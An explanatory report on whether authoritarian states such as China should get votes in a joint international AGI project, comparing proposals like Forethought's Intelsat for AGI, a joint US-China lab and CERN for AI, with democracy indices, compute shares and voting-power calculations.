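# Giving authoritarian member states shared control over a joint AGI project

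## What a joint AGI project is and which states count as authoritarian

A joint AGI project would be a programme in which several governments jointly sponsor and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. No such project exists as of December 2026. Researchers have drafted plans that borrow from older shared ventures such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the satellite organisation governments founded in the 1960s. Any such plan must specify which governments would share control. This is hardest to decide for authoritarian states, where voters cannot remove the rulers through free and fair elections.

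Suppose the United States and some of its allies have started a project of this kind, and China asks for a seat on the board. A seat would let China object if the United States tried to use the system to secure American dominance, and would give China less reason to race ahead with its own system. It would also give the Chinese Communist Party a say over a technology that could make surveillance and censorship much cheaper. Refusing would deny the party that say, but it would leave the world's second AI power with a strong motive to build a rival system.

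How much a share of control is worth depends on what the project is building, and definitions of AGI differ in how capable the system must be. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a demanding definition. The system must do nearly every economically useful human task more cheaply than the relevant people, at any level of expertise. The note counts a project as international only if the governments of several countries sponsor it and meaningfully oversee it. This excludes a private company with foreign investors and a treaty that only limits what national laboratories may do.

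The project would produce a set of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training is a huge expense before anyone uses the model, while the cost of running it (inference) grows with the number of users. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) base much of their case for pooling on this difference, since governments can split a fixed training cost that none of them could afford alone. Extrapolating from past growth, they projected that the leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips would cost about $20.6 billion, though they warn that this method has serious limitations. The cost structure also creates a security problem, because a state that took the finished weights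 for itself would avoid the training cost and need only enough computing power for inference.

### Why the first AGI could bring unusual power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the argument that the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world. If the system can do the work of AI researchers, the project can use many copies of it to design a better successor, which then does the research better still. Writers on AI call a rapid version of this loop an intelligence explosion. By the end, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly or disarm other military powers without bloodshed. In a joint project, the governing board is the obvious candidate to decide whose instructions the system follows.

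The loop matters because it can increase the advantage that a lead of a given number of months provides. Suppose the project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI software gets three times more efficient each year. The project's software is then about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. Forethought's note on project design considers a much faster case, in which efficiency rises 100,000-fold within one year. At that pace, a six-month lead would make the project's software about 300 times as efficient as the rival's.

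Forethought calls this scenario speculative and also describes one in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. The outcome depends largely on how fast the loop runs, how long it lasts and whether the project can keep it going without outside suppliers. Other countries might also force the leader to share by threatening war or withholding the equipment that chipmakers need. A broad coalition weakens this outside pressure, because it may contain the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer strong states outside. A joint project would therefore let members restrain the leading state but make the project itself harder for outsiders to restrain, so it matters more which states are members. If there is no intelligence explosion, a board seat would be more like a stake in Airbus, which brings jobs and revenue but not dominance.

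### Votes, access and income

A member might get a vote on the project's decisions, use of its models or a share of its profits, and these need not come together. Forethought's plan separates them. A country that stays outside the project but stops training frontier models would be "in good standing". It would receive some equity and cheap, restricted access to the models through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. Companies could also buy equity and collect the returns, but only countries could vote.

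The plan offers each country in good standing a modest income. It reserves 10% of the equity for these countries, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. If every country in the world qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the total equity, nearly all of it because of its population.

A government's access to a model can range from using it through an API to holding its weights. A government that uses an API depends on the operator, which can refuse requests, weaken the service or end it. Abecassis and colleagues treat this dependence as a danger for mid-sized states that rely on American or Chinese models, but it is a safeguard for a project whose members worry about an authoritarian customer. A government that holds the weights can run the model without anyone's permission and can try to train away the restrictions that its makers built in. Forethought proposes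 an option between these two, if engineers can make it work. Each founding member would store an encrypted part of the weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

When China asks for a board seat, it is asking for a vote. The project could refuse the vote and still offer China API access and income. It could also, in principle, grant the vote and withhold the model weights.

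### Which states count as authoritarian

Whether China is authoritarian is not in serious dispute. Other states that matter for AI are harder to place, and any rule that ties membership to democracy needs some way of sorting them. The most detailed scheme comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, use four classes:

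- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basics such as freedom of expression and association.
- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they fall short of free and fair, or the freedoms around them are too weak.
- An electoral democracy chooses its executive in free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory levels of suffrage, expression and association.
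- A liberal democracy adds courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties and equality before the law.

At the end of 2025 there were 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies, according to V-Dem figures reported by the pro-democracy group Democracy Without Borders. That makes 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Nord and colleagues say 21 countries are so close to the line between the two that measurement error could have misclassified them, and they put the true number of democracies between 74 and 95. They estimate that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, but that share would fall to roughly 56% if India counted as a democracy.

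The American organisation Freedom House assesses something somewhat different, the rights people enjoy in practice. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators, for a total of up to 100, and labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Democracy Without Borders reports that, of 195 countries and 13 territories, 89 were rated Free, 52 Partly Free and 67 Not Free. The table sets V-Dem's classes beside the scores in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* for some of the states most likely to come up in arguments about an AGI project. It includes Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips come from, and four countries that Forethought considers essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

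| State | V-Dem class, end of 2025 | Freedom House score and status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | 81, Free |
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 25, Not Free |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free |
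| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free |
| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | 93, Free |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 83, Free |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | 96, Free |
| Netherlands | Liberal democracy | 97, Free |
| Germany | Liberal democracy | 95, Free |

The choice of index would determine whether some states could join. A project that admitted only the countries V-Dem classes as democracies would exclude India and Singapore, whereas one that excluded only the countries Freedom House rates Not Free would admit both. V-Dem's classes are also a poor guide to how repressive an autocracy is, because they depend on whether the country holds multiparty elections. Russia holds them, so a rule against closed autocracies alone would let it apply but exclude Qatar, even though Freedom House rates Russia as less free, with a score of 12 to Qatar's 25.

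V-Dem's 2026 report does not class the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. Nord and colleagues record a fall from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025 on their liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, and attribute it mainly to the growth of presidential power at the expense of Congress. The 2025 score does not reflect any decline in the quality of elections since the 2024 vote, because V-Dem reassesses those indicators only in election years. Freedom House recorded a more gradual decline, of 3 points in 2025 and 12 since 2005, and still rates the country Free. Both organisations therefore count the most likely leader of a joint project as a democracy, though a declining one. A project open only to V-Dem's liberal democracies would have to exclude the United States, along with Britain and Canada. The project's rules on suspension would need to cover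 what happens if a leading member stops being a democracy.

Neither index shows much about who holds power inside an autocracy, which matters a good deal for a project that gives states votes. In a party-led autocracy, the ruling party controls careers, and its senior figures can bargain with the leader and sometimes replace him. A board seat for such a state gives a vote to an organisation whose interests will outlast its leader. Under personal rule, one man controls appointments, the security services and the succession, and the institutions around him have little power of their own, so a board seat comes close to giving him a personal vote. Most autocracies lie somewhere between these types and can shift towards one or the other. China's Communist Party has governed since 1949, but Xi Jinping has taken much of its power for himself, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit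 on the presidency. In the Gulf monarchies, ruling families hold power, and some share it more widely among their members than others.

### How AI computing power is divided

Computing power, or compute, is the other factor that determines how seriously a project must take a state's request to join. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts the American share of all AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips that China makes for itself. The gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. According to the report, China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models.

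These figures, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, come largely from customs records. Older figures come from a list of known computing clusters, which Epoch AI used to estimate China's share at 15% in May 2025. The drop from 15% to 10% is thus partly due to a change of method and does not show a Chinese decline. The list was also far from complete. Abecassis and colleagues used it to put the total for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in October 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit). Seven months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million. Growth cannot account for most of that difference. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise warned that the list's Chinese numbers covered only verified systems and were lower bounds.

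Smuggling makes China's total compute more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illicitly through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. The top of that range exceeds the median by less than 5% of the world total. China might therefore have somewhat more compute than the headline figure, but no plausible amount of smuggling would bring it near the United States.

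National shares of compute are also a weaker measure of control than they seem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are open to remote users through cloud services, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Governments that wanted to pool compute would have to persuade or compel such companies to take part. The Gulf states are courting AI developers with energy and capital, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but hosting a data centre would not by itself give them control over the models inside it. Nearly every state also depends on one supplier, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) traces almost all of the computing power behind notable AI models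 to a single chip foundry in Taiwan.

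## Who could join under the existing proposals

Most proposals for a joint AGI project would admit states based on what they could contribute or the harm they could do from outside. Few require members to be democracies. China would be an equal partner under one proposal and excluded under another.

### Nine founders and an invitation to China

In Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", the philosopher William MacAskill names nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have arrangements for sharing secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. He adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the chip supply chain depends on them, which gives them leverage over anyone who wants to build AGI. All nine are democracies, and MacAskill prefers a democratic coalition, but he picks these states for trust and leverage.

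Taiwan, a liberal democracy, has at least as much leverage over chips, yet MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China, a closed autocracy, more likely to join. Taiwan could apply later, but it would not have a founder's rights. His draft treaty refers to it as Chinese Taipei, the name it uses at the Olympics.

MacAskill proposes inviting China to join as a non-founding member, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. A country that joined would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that make up training), and would have to accept checks that the resulting model could not automate much AI research. In return it would receive votes, profits in proportion to its investment and the right to buy frontier chips, which the United States has restricted for Chinese buyers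 since 2022. The draft treaty contains no democracy test, and members would need a two-thirds majority to reject an applicant that was willing to pay and follow the rules.

China probably would not want such a seat, because it would give up an independent frontier programme for a minority stake in an organisation where the United States held 52% of the votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. MacAskill concedes that his plan is less likely to bring China in than a UN-led project would be, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

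The plan also makes an offer to states that stay outside. A country keeps its good standing if it trains no model above the threshold without permission and does not attack members, by cyber means or otherwise. A government that jails its critics could meet both conditions. In return, a country in good standing would receive income, restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke either condition would lose all AI-related trade.

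*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership open only to allied governments and companies. It argues for including allies because they could otherwise withhold resources from an American project and put them into a joint project of their own, which would reduce the US lead over China. This threat is weaker than it sounds because the East Asian allies rely on American forces for their defence. The alliance requirement also doesn't reliably exclude autocracies such as Qatar, which the United States designated a major non-NATO ally in 2022.

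### A laboratory shared by the two rivals

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that China join as an equal from the start. They argue that the race itself is dangerous. If advanced AI gives its owner unassailable military dominance, the country that comes second risks annihilation in a later war, so a government that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival finishes.

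Goldstein and Salib think arms control, the usual answer to such a race, would fail here. When the United States and Russia agreed to cut their missile launchers, each could spend the savings on something more useful. But a country that stopped building frontier AI models would also give up civilian benefits, because the same system that plans a military campaign may speed up science and cure diseases.

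Unlike missiles, AI models are software, so the leading country can give its rival a copy and keep the original. If both countries always had the best model, neither could use a better one to dominate the other, and the country that had been behind would have no reason to strike first. But a promise to share is not credible on its own, because either government could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments jointly own the best AI laboratory in the world. As long as the laboratory stays ahead of every other developer, each government knows that its rival has nothing better.

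Under this proposal, the United States and China would merge a leading laboratory from each country, for example combining OpenAI and DeepSeek as "OpenSeek". Both governments would channel their AI investment into the joint project so that it could pay the highest salaries and buy the most chips. The project would train one base model, then fine-tune a version for each country's politics and values. The governments would also split inference compute roughly equally, because a country that could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the model as its rival would gain little from having it. Since the two countries would no longer be racing each other, both would have less reason to skimp on safety.

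The claim that joint ownership solves the credibility problem is the plan's weak point, because either government could still run a secret laboratory, staff it with people trained in the joint one and start from the latest shared model. Goldstein and Salib count the free flow of ideas between the two sides as an advantage, but it would also help a secret project. The joint laboratory's size would offer some protection, since a secret rival would probably need many chips to overtake it. Each government would still want proof that the other had not set those chips aside, so the plan needs much of the verification that an arms control treaty would.

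Splitting inference compute equally would also be a huge concession for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. To equalize their shares by transfer alone, the United States would have to hand over about 31% of the world total, most of which belongs to private companies. The alternative is to let China's stock grow about sevenfold while the American stock stays the same. These figures include training compute as well as inference, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the concession. But without an equal split, the argument about preventive attack is much weaker, because China would have the same model but far fewer copies of it.

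The essay is about the balance between two superpowers and gives no other country a vote or a right of access. It also puts no limits on the Chinese version. Fitting a model to China's "political context" could mean training it to censor, and the proposal gives the American side no way to object.

Official diplomacy between the United States and China has not come close to creating a shared laboratory. In September 2026 Elon Musk called for American and Chinese laboratories to cooperate, but experts thought Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were unlikely to reach a sweeping deal when they met later that month (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). The two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

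*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also starts with the United States and China, but its purpose is the opposite. This draft treaty would stop all states from advancing towards superintelligence, the kind of restraint that Goldstein and Salib call a nonstarter. The two countries would be the initial members of its executive council because no AI agreement can work without them, and other states with power over AI development could join later. A plan that chooses its founding members by their existing power will include China, whether it aims to build the technology or to stop it.

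### Coalitions without either superpower

European proposals start from a different worry, that the continent will depend on AI systems it does not control. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a public institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years. The founders would be the states of the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. These three countries have AI hubs in London, Zurich and Toronto, and all three could pay a substantial share. The blueprint also presents including Britain and Canada as a way to strengthen ties with them at a time of American isolationism.

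Later entrants could join as full or partial members. Full members would vote and have access to the models in the upper security tier, while partial members would have access only to lower-security work, such as cloud-based products and non-sensitive research. Both would pay and meet criteria set in advance. Petropoulos and colleagues say these criteria "could potentially" cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. This is as close as any plan discussed here comes to a test of regime type, and the test would be optional.

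They are firmer about security and want to keep sensitive technology away from geopolitical competitors. The institution could refuse a company with worrying ties to an untrusted government, even if the company came from a full-member country. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could still take part in specific programmes under strict controls, so researchers in an autocracy might contribute even though their government had no seat.

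Tying membership to the EU also means accepting whatever governments EU states have. V-Dem classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy for years under Viktor Orbán, and Hungary would have entered as a full member then unless the founders had written democratic criteria that also applied to EU states. The blueprint allows a member to be suspended or expelled, but the examples it gives are leaking technology and deliberate obstruction.

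Abecassis and colleagues define eligibility by capability. Their partnership is for "AI bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and computing power but too little scale to sustain frontier development alone. This excludes the United States and China, which already have that scale. The partnership is meant to spare its members a choice between depending on American and Chinese systems and growing weaker by holding back from them as the frontier states pull ahead. Its members would have researchers to draw on, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

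The blueprint lists democratic values among the things the partnership would protect, but its definition of a bridge power does not mention elections. The blueprint names no members. The founders would choose them, for roles ranging from founding member to research partner. If they chose by capability, they could easily admit an autocracy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of AI rules outside the two leading powers, includes the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and India, all of which V-Dem classes as autocracies. The study checked its selection with a score based on six equally weighted groups of factors. One group combines democracy with AI-governance institutions, so a rich state with plenty of computing power can offset a low rating for democracy.

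A bridge-power partnership would give the Emirates a say in how the models work, which they don't get by buying American models. The other members would have to weigh Emirati money and energy against the risk of sharing frontier technology with a closed autocracy. The blueprint says only that participation should take national security risks into account.

### A project open to every state

A UN-led project would avoid the problem of choosing members, because almost every state already belongs to the UN. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) describes a report written for the General Assembly, but it concerns the global governance of AGI rather than the running of a laboratory. On a worldwide laboratory, *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international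 body control the development of nuclear weapons and energy. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, partly because it would have removed the great powers' veto over punishing violators.

Opening the project to all states would admit 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, by V-Dem's count. If the Security Council controlled it, China and Russia could each block decisions. MacAskill grants that a UN project would have more legitimacy, but he prefers his own plan because a UN project would involve concessions to authoritarian countries and risk stalemate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that those who now hold power and money would have little reason to support such a project, and that it would struggle to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

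China promotes open membership in its own diplomacy. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Members need only be sovereign states. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts this with bodies whose members must share certain values, and suggests that many governments will find it more attractive than having to prove they are the right kind of state. The organisation is a diplomatic body, not an AGI project, but a joint project with a democracy test would have to compete with its open membership.

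### Shares instead of seats

In Bostrom's own model, which needs no treaty, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals of the United States to invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. A foreign government that owned part of the leading company would profit from its success and have some say in its decisions, so it would have less reason to sabotage the company. Bostrom thinks this might reduce the urgency or scale of China's own AGI efforts, but does not expect China to abandon them at present.

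The model can separate profits from control by using several classes of shares. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a class A share carries 1 vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, while the other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Suppose a company issues 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C. If an authoritarian government's fund bought 200 class A shares, it would receive 20% of the profits but only 1.7% of the votes.

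The host government would keep further controls. CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment, can block a controlling stake and sometimes a large minority one, or restrict an investor's votes and access to information. The US government could also limit exports of the most capable systems, so a foreign shareholder would receive dividends from technology it could not use. Bostrom notes, however, that the purest form of the model would need special waivers to let investors from sanctioned countries take part.

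The argument that the model is inclusive is weaker for autocracies. Bostrom notes that an American national project would exclude about 96% of humanity from ownership, and suggests that governments and sovereign wealth funds could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. They could use internal democratic processes to decide how to vote. An authoritarian state's fund has no such process, so the rulers would control its votes and decide who receives its profits. A limit on each country's stake would not fully prevent autocracies from gaining influence, because several friendly monarchies could each buy up to the limit, and a government can hold a stake indirectly through other listed companies.

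Gulf investors already fund the American AI industry. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reports that MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, gained substantially when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026. OpenAI had earlier named MGX as one of the four initial equity funders of Stargate, its data-centre venture.

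An investor such as MGX can profit from Anthropic but has little formal power over it, because a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists founder control first among its points from the company's filing to go public. An investor can also gain informal influence if the company expects to need its money again. Anthropic's needs are large, and the same article reports that the filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Going public should weaken this influence by letting the company raise capital from many more investors.

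The table compares the six main designs.

| Design | Who votes | Who gets access | Who is excluded | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, plus other countries that buy equity | Members, and non-members in good standing through a restricted API | States that train frontier models without approval or attack members | Intelligence ties and chips for founders, payment and conduct for others |
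| Joint US-China lab | The United States and China, with no voting rule specified | Both, with separate versions and about equal inference compute | All other states, by omission | Being one of the two leading AI powers |
| CERN for AI | Full members, starting with the EU/EEA, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Full members, with lower-security access for partial members | Geopolitical competitors | Trust and contribution, possibly also democracy |
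| Bridge-power partnership | Member governments, with no list or voting rule yet | Members, on terms the founders would set | The United States and China | Significant AI capability below frontier scale |
| UN-led project | All UN members in principle, with vetoes if the Security Council is in charge | All UN members in principle | Almost no state | Statehood |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, possibly with extra votes for those from countries that accept an AI framework | Customers, within the host government's export limits | Investors that the host government blocks | Money and the host government's consent |

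## How votes and vetoes divide control

A state's share of the votes on a board is a poor guide to how much control it has. If decisions need a simple majority, a member with 52% of the votes decides every question, and the other members have no control. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, the same member cannot pass a proposal without another member's support, but it can block any proposal by withholding its own. It therefore has a veto, even if no clause in the treaty grants one.

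MacAskill borrowed his voting rules from Intelsat, whose 1964 rules guaranteed the United States a veto. In 1973, the members switched to rules that removed it.

### How Intelsat limited the American vote

Intelsat weighted its members' votes by quota, which also set each member's share of the costs and ownership. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which reproduces the original treaty, lists quotas of 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Later members could hold no more than 17% between them, and existing quotas would shrink in proportion to make room, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%.

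Intelsat's voting rules let the United States pass ordinary decisions alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite and the budget, it needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had a combined 8.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. For a few matters that could hold up construction, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, exactly those three countries' share, if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), this kept the Europeans from blocking these matters permanently, while the United States still needed some allied support.

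COMSAT, the American company that cast the US votes, also managed the satellite system, which gave it some control beyond its votes. It prepared the budgets, recommended a type of satellite and evaluated bids, although the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. A board can vote only on the options presented to it, so whoever prepares them can favour one. The company that built AGI for a joint project would be in a similar position, and it would probably understand the AGI better than most of the governments on the board.

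Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969 and took 27 months. Under the new terms, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other members divided any excess equally. Since 40% is more than a third, a plain two-thirds rule would have preserved the American veto. The negotiators therefore allowed a substantive proposal to pass with the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however many votes those three had. On a board of about twenty, the United States and two allies could not stop a proposal that everyone else supported. A document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives listed the end of the American veto among the results.

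Abbott Washburn chaired the American delegation for most of the talks. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), he recalled that COMSAT expected other countries' use of the system to grow faster than American use, so the US share would shrink anyway. By 1996 COMSAT's investment share had fallen to 19%, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The country leading in AGI might instead expect its lead to grow. Forethought notes that a country whose lead was likely to grow would be less willing to accept a smaller say later in return for control now. Other governments should therefore be wary of accepting an American veto on the promise that it will be removed later.

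In a 1968 White House memo, *INTELSAT Conference*, the Office of Telecommunications Management also warned that an assembly with one vote per state might make decisions that harmed the largest users, above all the United States. The final agreement included such an assembly but left the board, whose votes were weighted, to run the system. An AGI project open to every state would face the same choice between equal and weighted votes, and its assembly would have more autocracies than democracies.

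Intelsat's members rarely outvoted one another. Forethought reports that they took most early decisions unanimously, and COMSAT told the GAO in 1996 that the organisation still typically worked by consensus. Voting rules affect decisions made by consensus too, because each member knows what would happen if the others forced a vote. Reaching consensus was slow, and some members complained that Intelsat could not keep up with changes in technology.

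### Measuring what a vote is worth

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. A member has a swing in each coalition that has enough votes to win but would lose without that member. The member's index is its share of all members' swings.

Early Intelsat is a simple example if Europe counts as one bloc and Canada, Australia and Japan as another. When the United States needed another 12.5% of the vote, Europe had enough votes to supply it, but the other three together did not. Every winning coalition therefore had to include both the United States and Europe, so each had a voting power index of 50% and the other three had zero.

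After 60 days of deadlock, the United States could win with Europe, with the other three, or with both blocs, and no coalition could win without it. Each bloc was indispensable only when it was the sole partner. The United States therefore had three of the five swings, for an index of 60%, and each bloc had one, for 20%. The deadlock rule cut Europe's index from 50% to 20%, although no member's votes had changed.

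### What China's votes would be worth

Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Non-members in good standing share 10%, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. Suppose China buys the full 23% and each group votes as a bloc.

On ordinary decisions the United States has a majority by itself, so its index is 100% and everyone else's is zero. Major decisions need two-thirds. They include choosing the company that develops the system, limiting the instructions it may follow, deploying a model and releasing its weights. Six coalitions reach two-thirds:

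| Coalition | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| US, other founders | 67% | US, other founders |
| US, China | 75% | US, China |
| US, other founders, good-standing group | 77% | US, other founders |
| US, China, good-standing group | 85% | US, China |
| US, other founders, China | 90% | US |
| All four | 100% | US |

The United States has six of the ten swings, an index of 60%. The other founders and China have two each, or 20%, and the good-standing group has none. China's 23% stake gives it no more power than the other founders' 15%, because the United States needs only another 14.7% to pass a major decision and either partner can supply it. Limiting China's stake to 14% would therefore stop the United States and China from passing major decisions by themselves.

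The United States has a veto, since everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. China has no veto because blocking takes just over a third, and even with the whole good-standing group it has 33%. China could never pass anything that the United States opposed, and could stop an American proposal only if the other founders also refused to support it. It would have influence when the United States and its allies disagreed, because China's votes could then replace the allies' votes.

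The index is a poor guide to how often such disputes would arise, because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. China's votes would rarely matter if the United States and its allies usually agreed, but they would matter a great deal if, for example, the United States wanted to deploy a model that all eight allies thought unsafe.

### Why the founder rule matters

In the table that sets out Forethought's plan, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty text that follows requires only the two-thirds of votes. The omission looks like an oversight, but the two versions distribute power very differently.

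The founder rule requires six of the nine founders to agree, so the United States cannot replace its allies with China. If the other eight founders vote as a bloc, no coalition can win without both the bloc and the United States. Each side then has an index of 50%, and China's drops to zero. China would have paid for 23% of the project without gaining power over ordinary or major decisions. It would still receive profits and access to chips, but the rule that protects the allies would make membership less attractive to China.

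Without the founder rule, the United States and China could use their 75% to release the model weights even if every other founder objected. They could also amend the treaty, since the draft counts amendments as major decisions. MacAskill wants the treaty to forbid an AI that is loyal to a single country or person, but the two governments could together remove that protection. One compromise would require the founders' consent for amendments and the release of weights, but not for other major decisions. China would then keep some influence over the project's work but could not help rewrite its basic terms.

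Treating the eight other founders as a bloc hides how close some of these results are. If all eight vote with the United States, together they have 67%, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight divided their 15% equally, each would have nearly 1.9%, so a single dissenter would leave the rest short and in need of votes from China or the good-standing group. The table shows how the index changes if the eight vote separately, with their shares of the index added together.

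| Rule for major decisions | US | Other founders | China | Good-standing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes, founders as a bloc | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Two-thirds of votes, founders separately | 52% | 12% | 21% | 15% |
| Founder rule added, founders as a bloc | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Founder rule added, founders separately | 21% | 65% | 7% | 7% |

If the founders vote separately, the founder rule still weakens China but no longer makes its votes worthless. The United States might persuade only five of the eight other founders, which would satisfy the founder rule but bring its side to only 61% of the votes. It would then need China or the good-standing group to reach two-thirds. The last row understates the United States' power, because the United States keeps its veto and the other founders' figure combines eight separate voters who may disagree.

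The good-standing group might not be able to vote. In the draft treaty, influence over decisions is a benefit of membership, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board. A country that only kept its good standing would invest nothing. Intelsat let small investors combine their quotas to share a representative, and an AGI project could do something similar. If the group had no votes and the other founders voted as a bloc, the index would remain 60% for the United States, 20% for China and 20% for the other founders.

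A larger problem arises if China does not buy the 23%. Companies may buy it instead, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. The same could happen at the start, before anyone had bought the later shares, when the project would be choosing its developer and setting limits on the AI's instructions. The treaty could prevent this by requiring major decisions to have the support of two-thirds of all planned equity, including shares that are unsold or carry no votes. The founder rule would also help, since the United States would still need five allies.

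### A board on which two rivals hold vetoes

Equal vetoes would give China far more power than a minority stake. Goldstein and Salib leave open how the two governments would make decisions in the joint laboratory, but a natural rule for equal partners is that both must agree. Deciding jointly would require far more of the governments than their dialogue on AI risks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) favors limiting that dialogue to an exchange of technical practices, without negotiations.

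If two governments must both agree, the only winning coalition contains both, so each has a voting-power index of 50%. Neither could deploy a model, change its instructions or release its weights without the other's consent. This would be a strong safeguard against domination by one country, as long as neither could take the weights and continue alone. It would not protect outsiders or the governments' own citizens if the two governments agreed to use the system against them.

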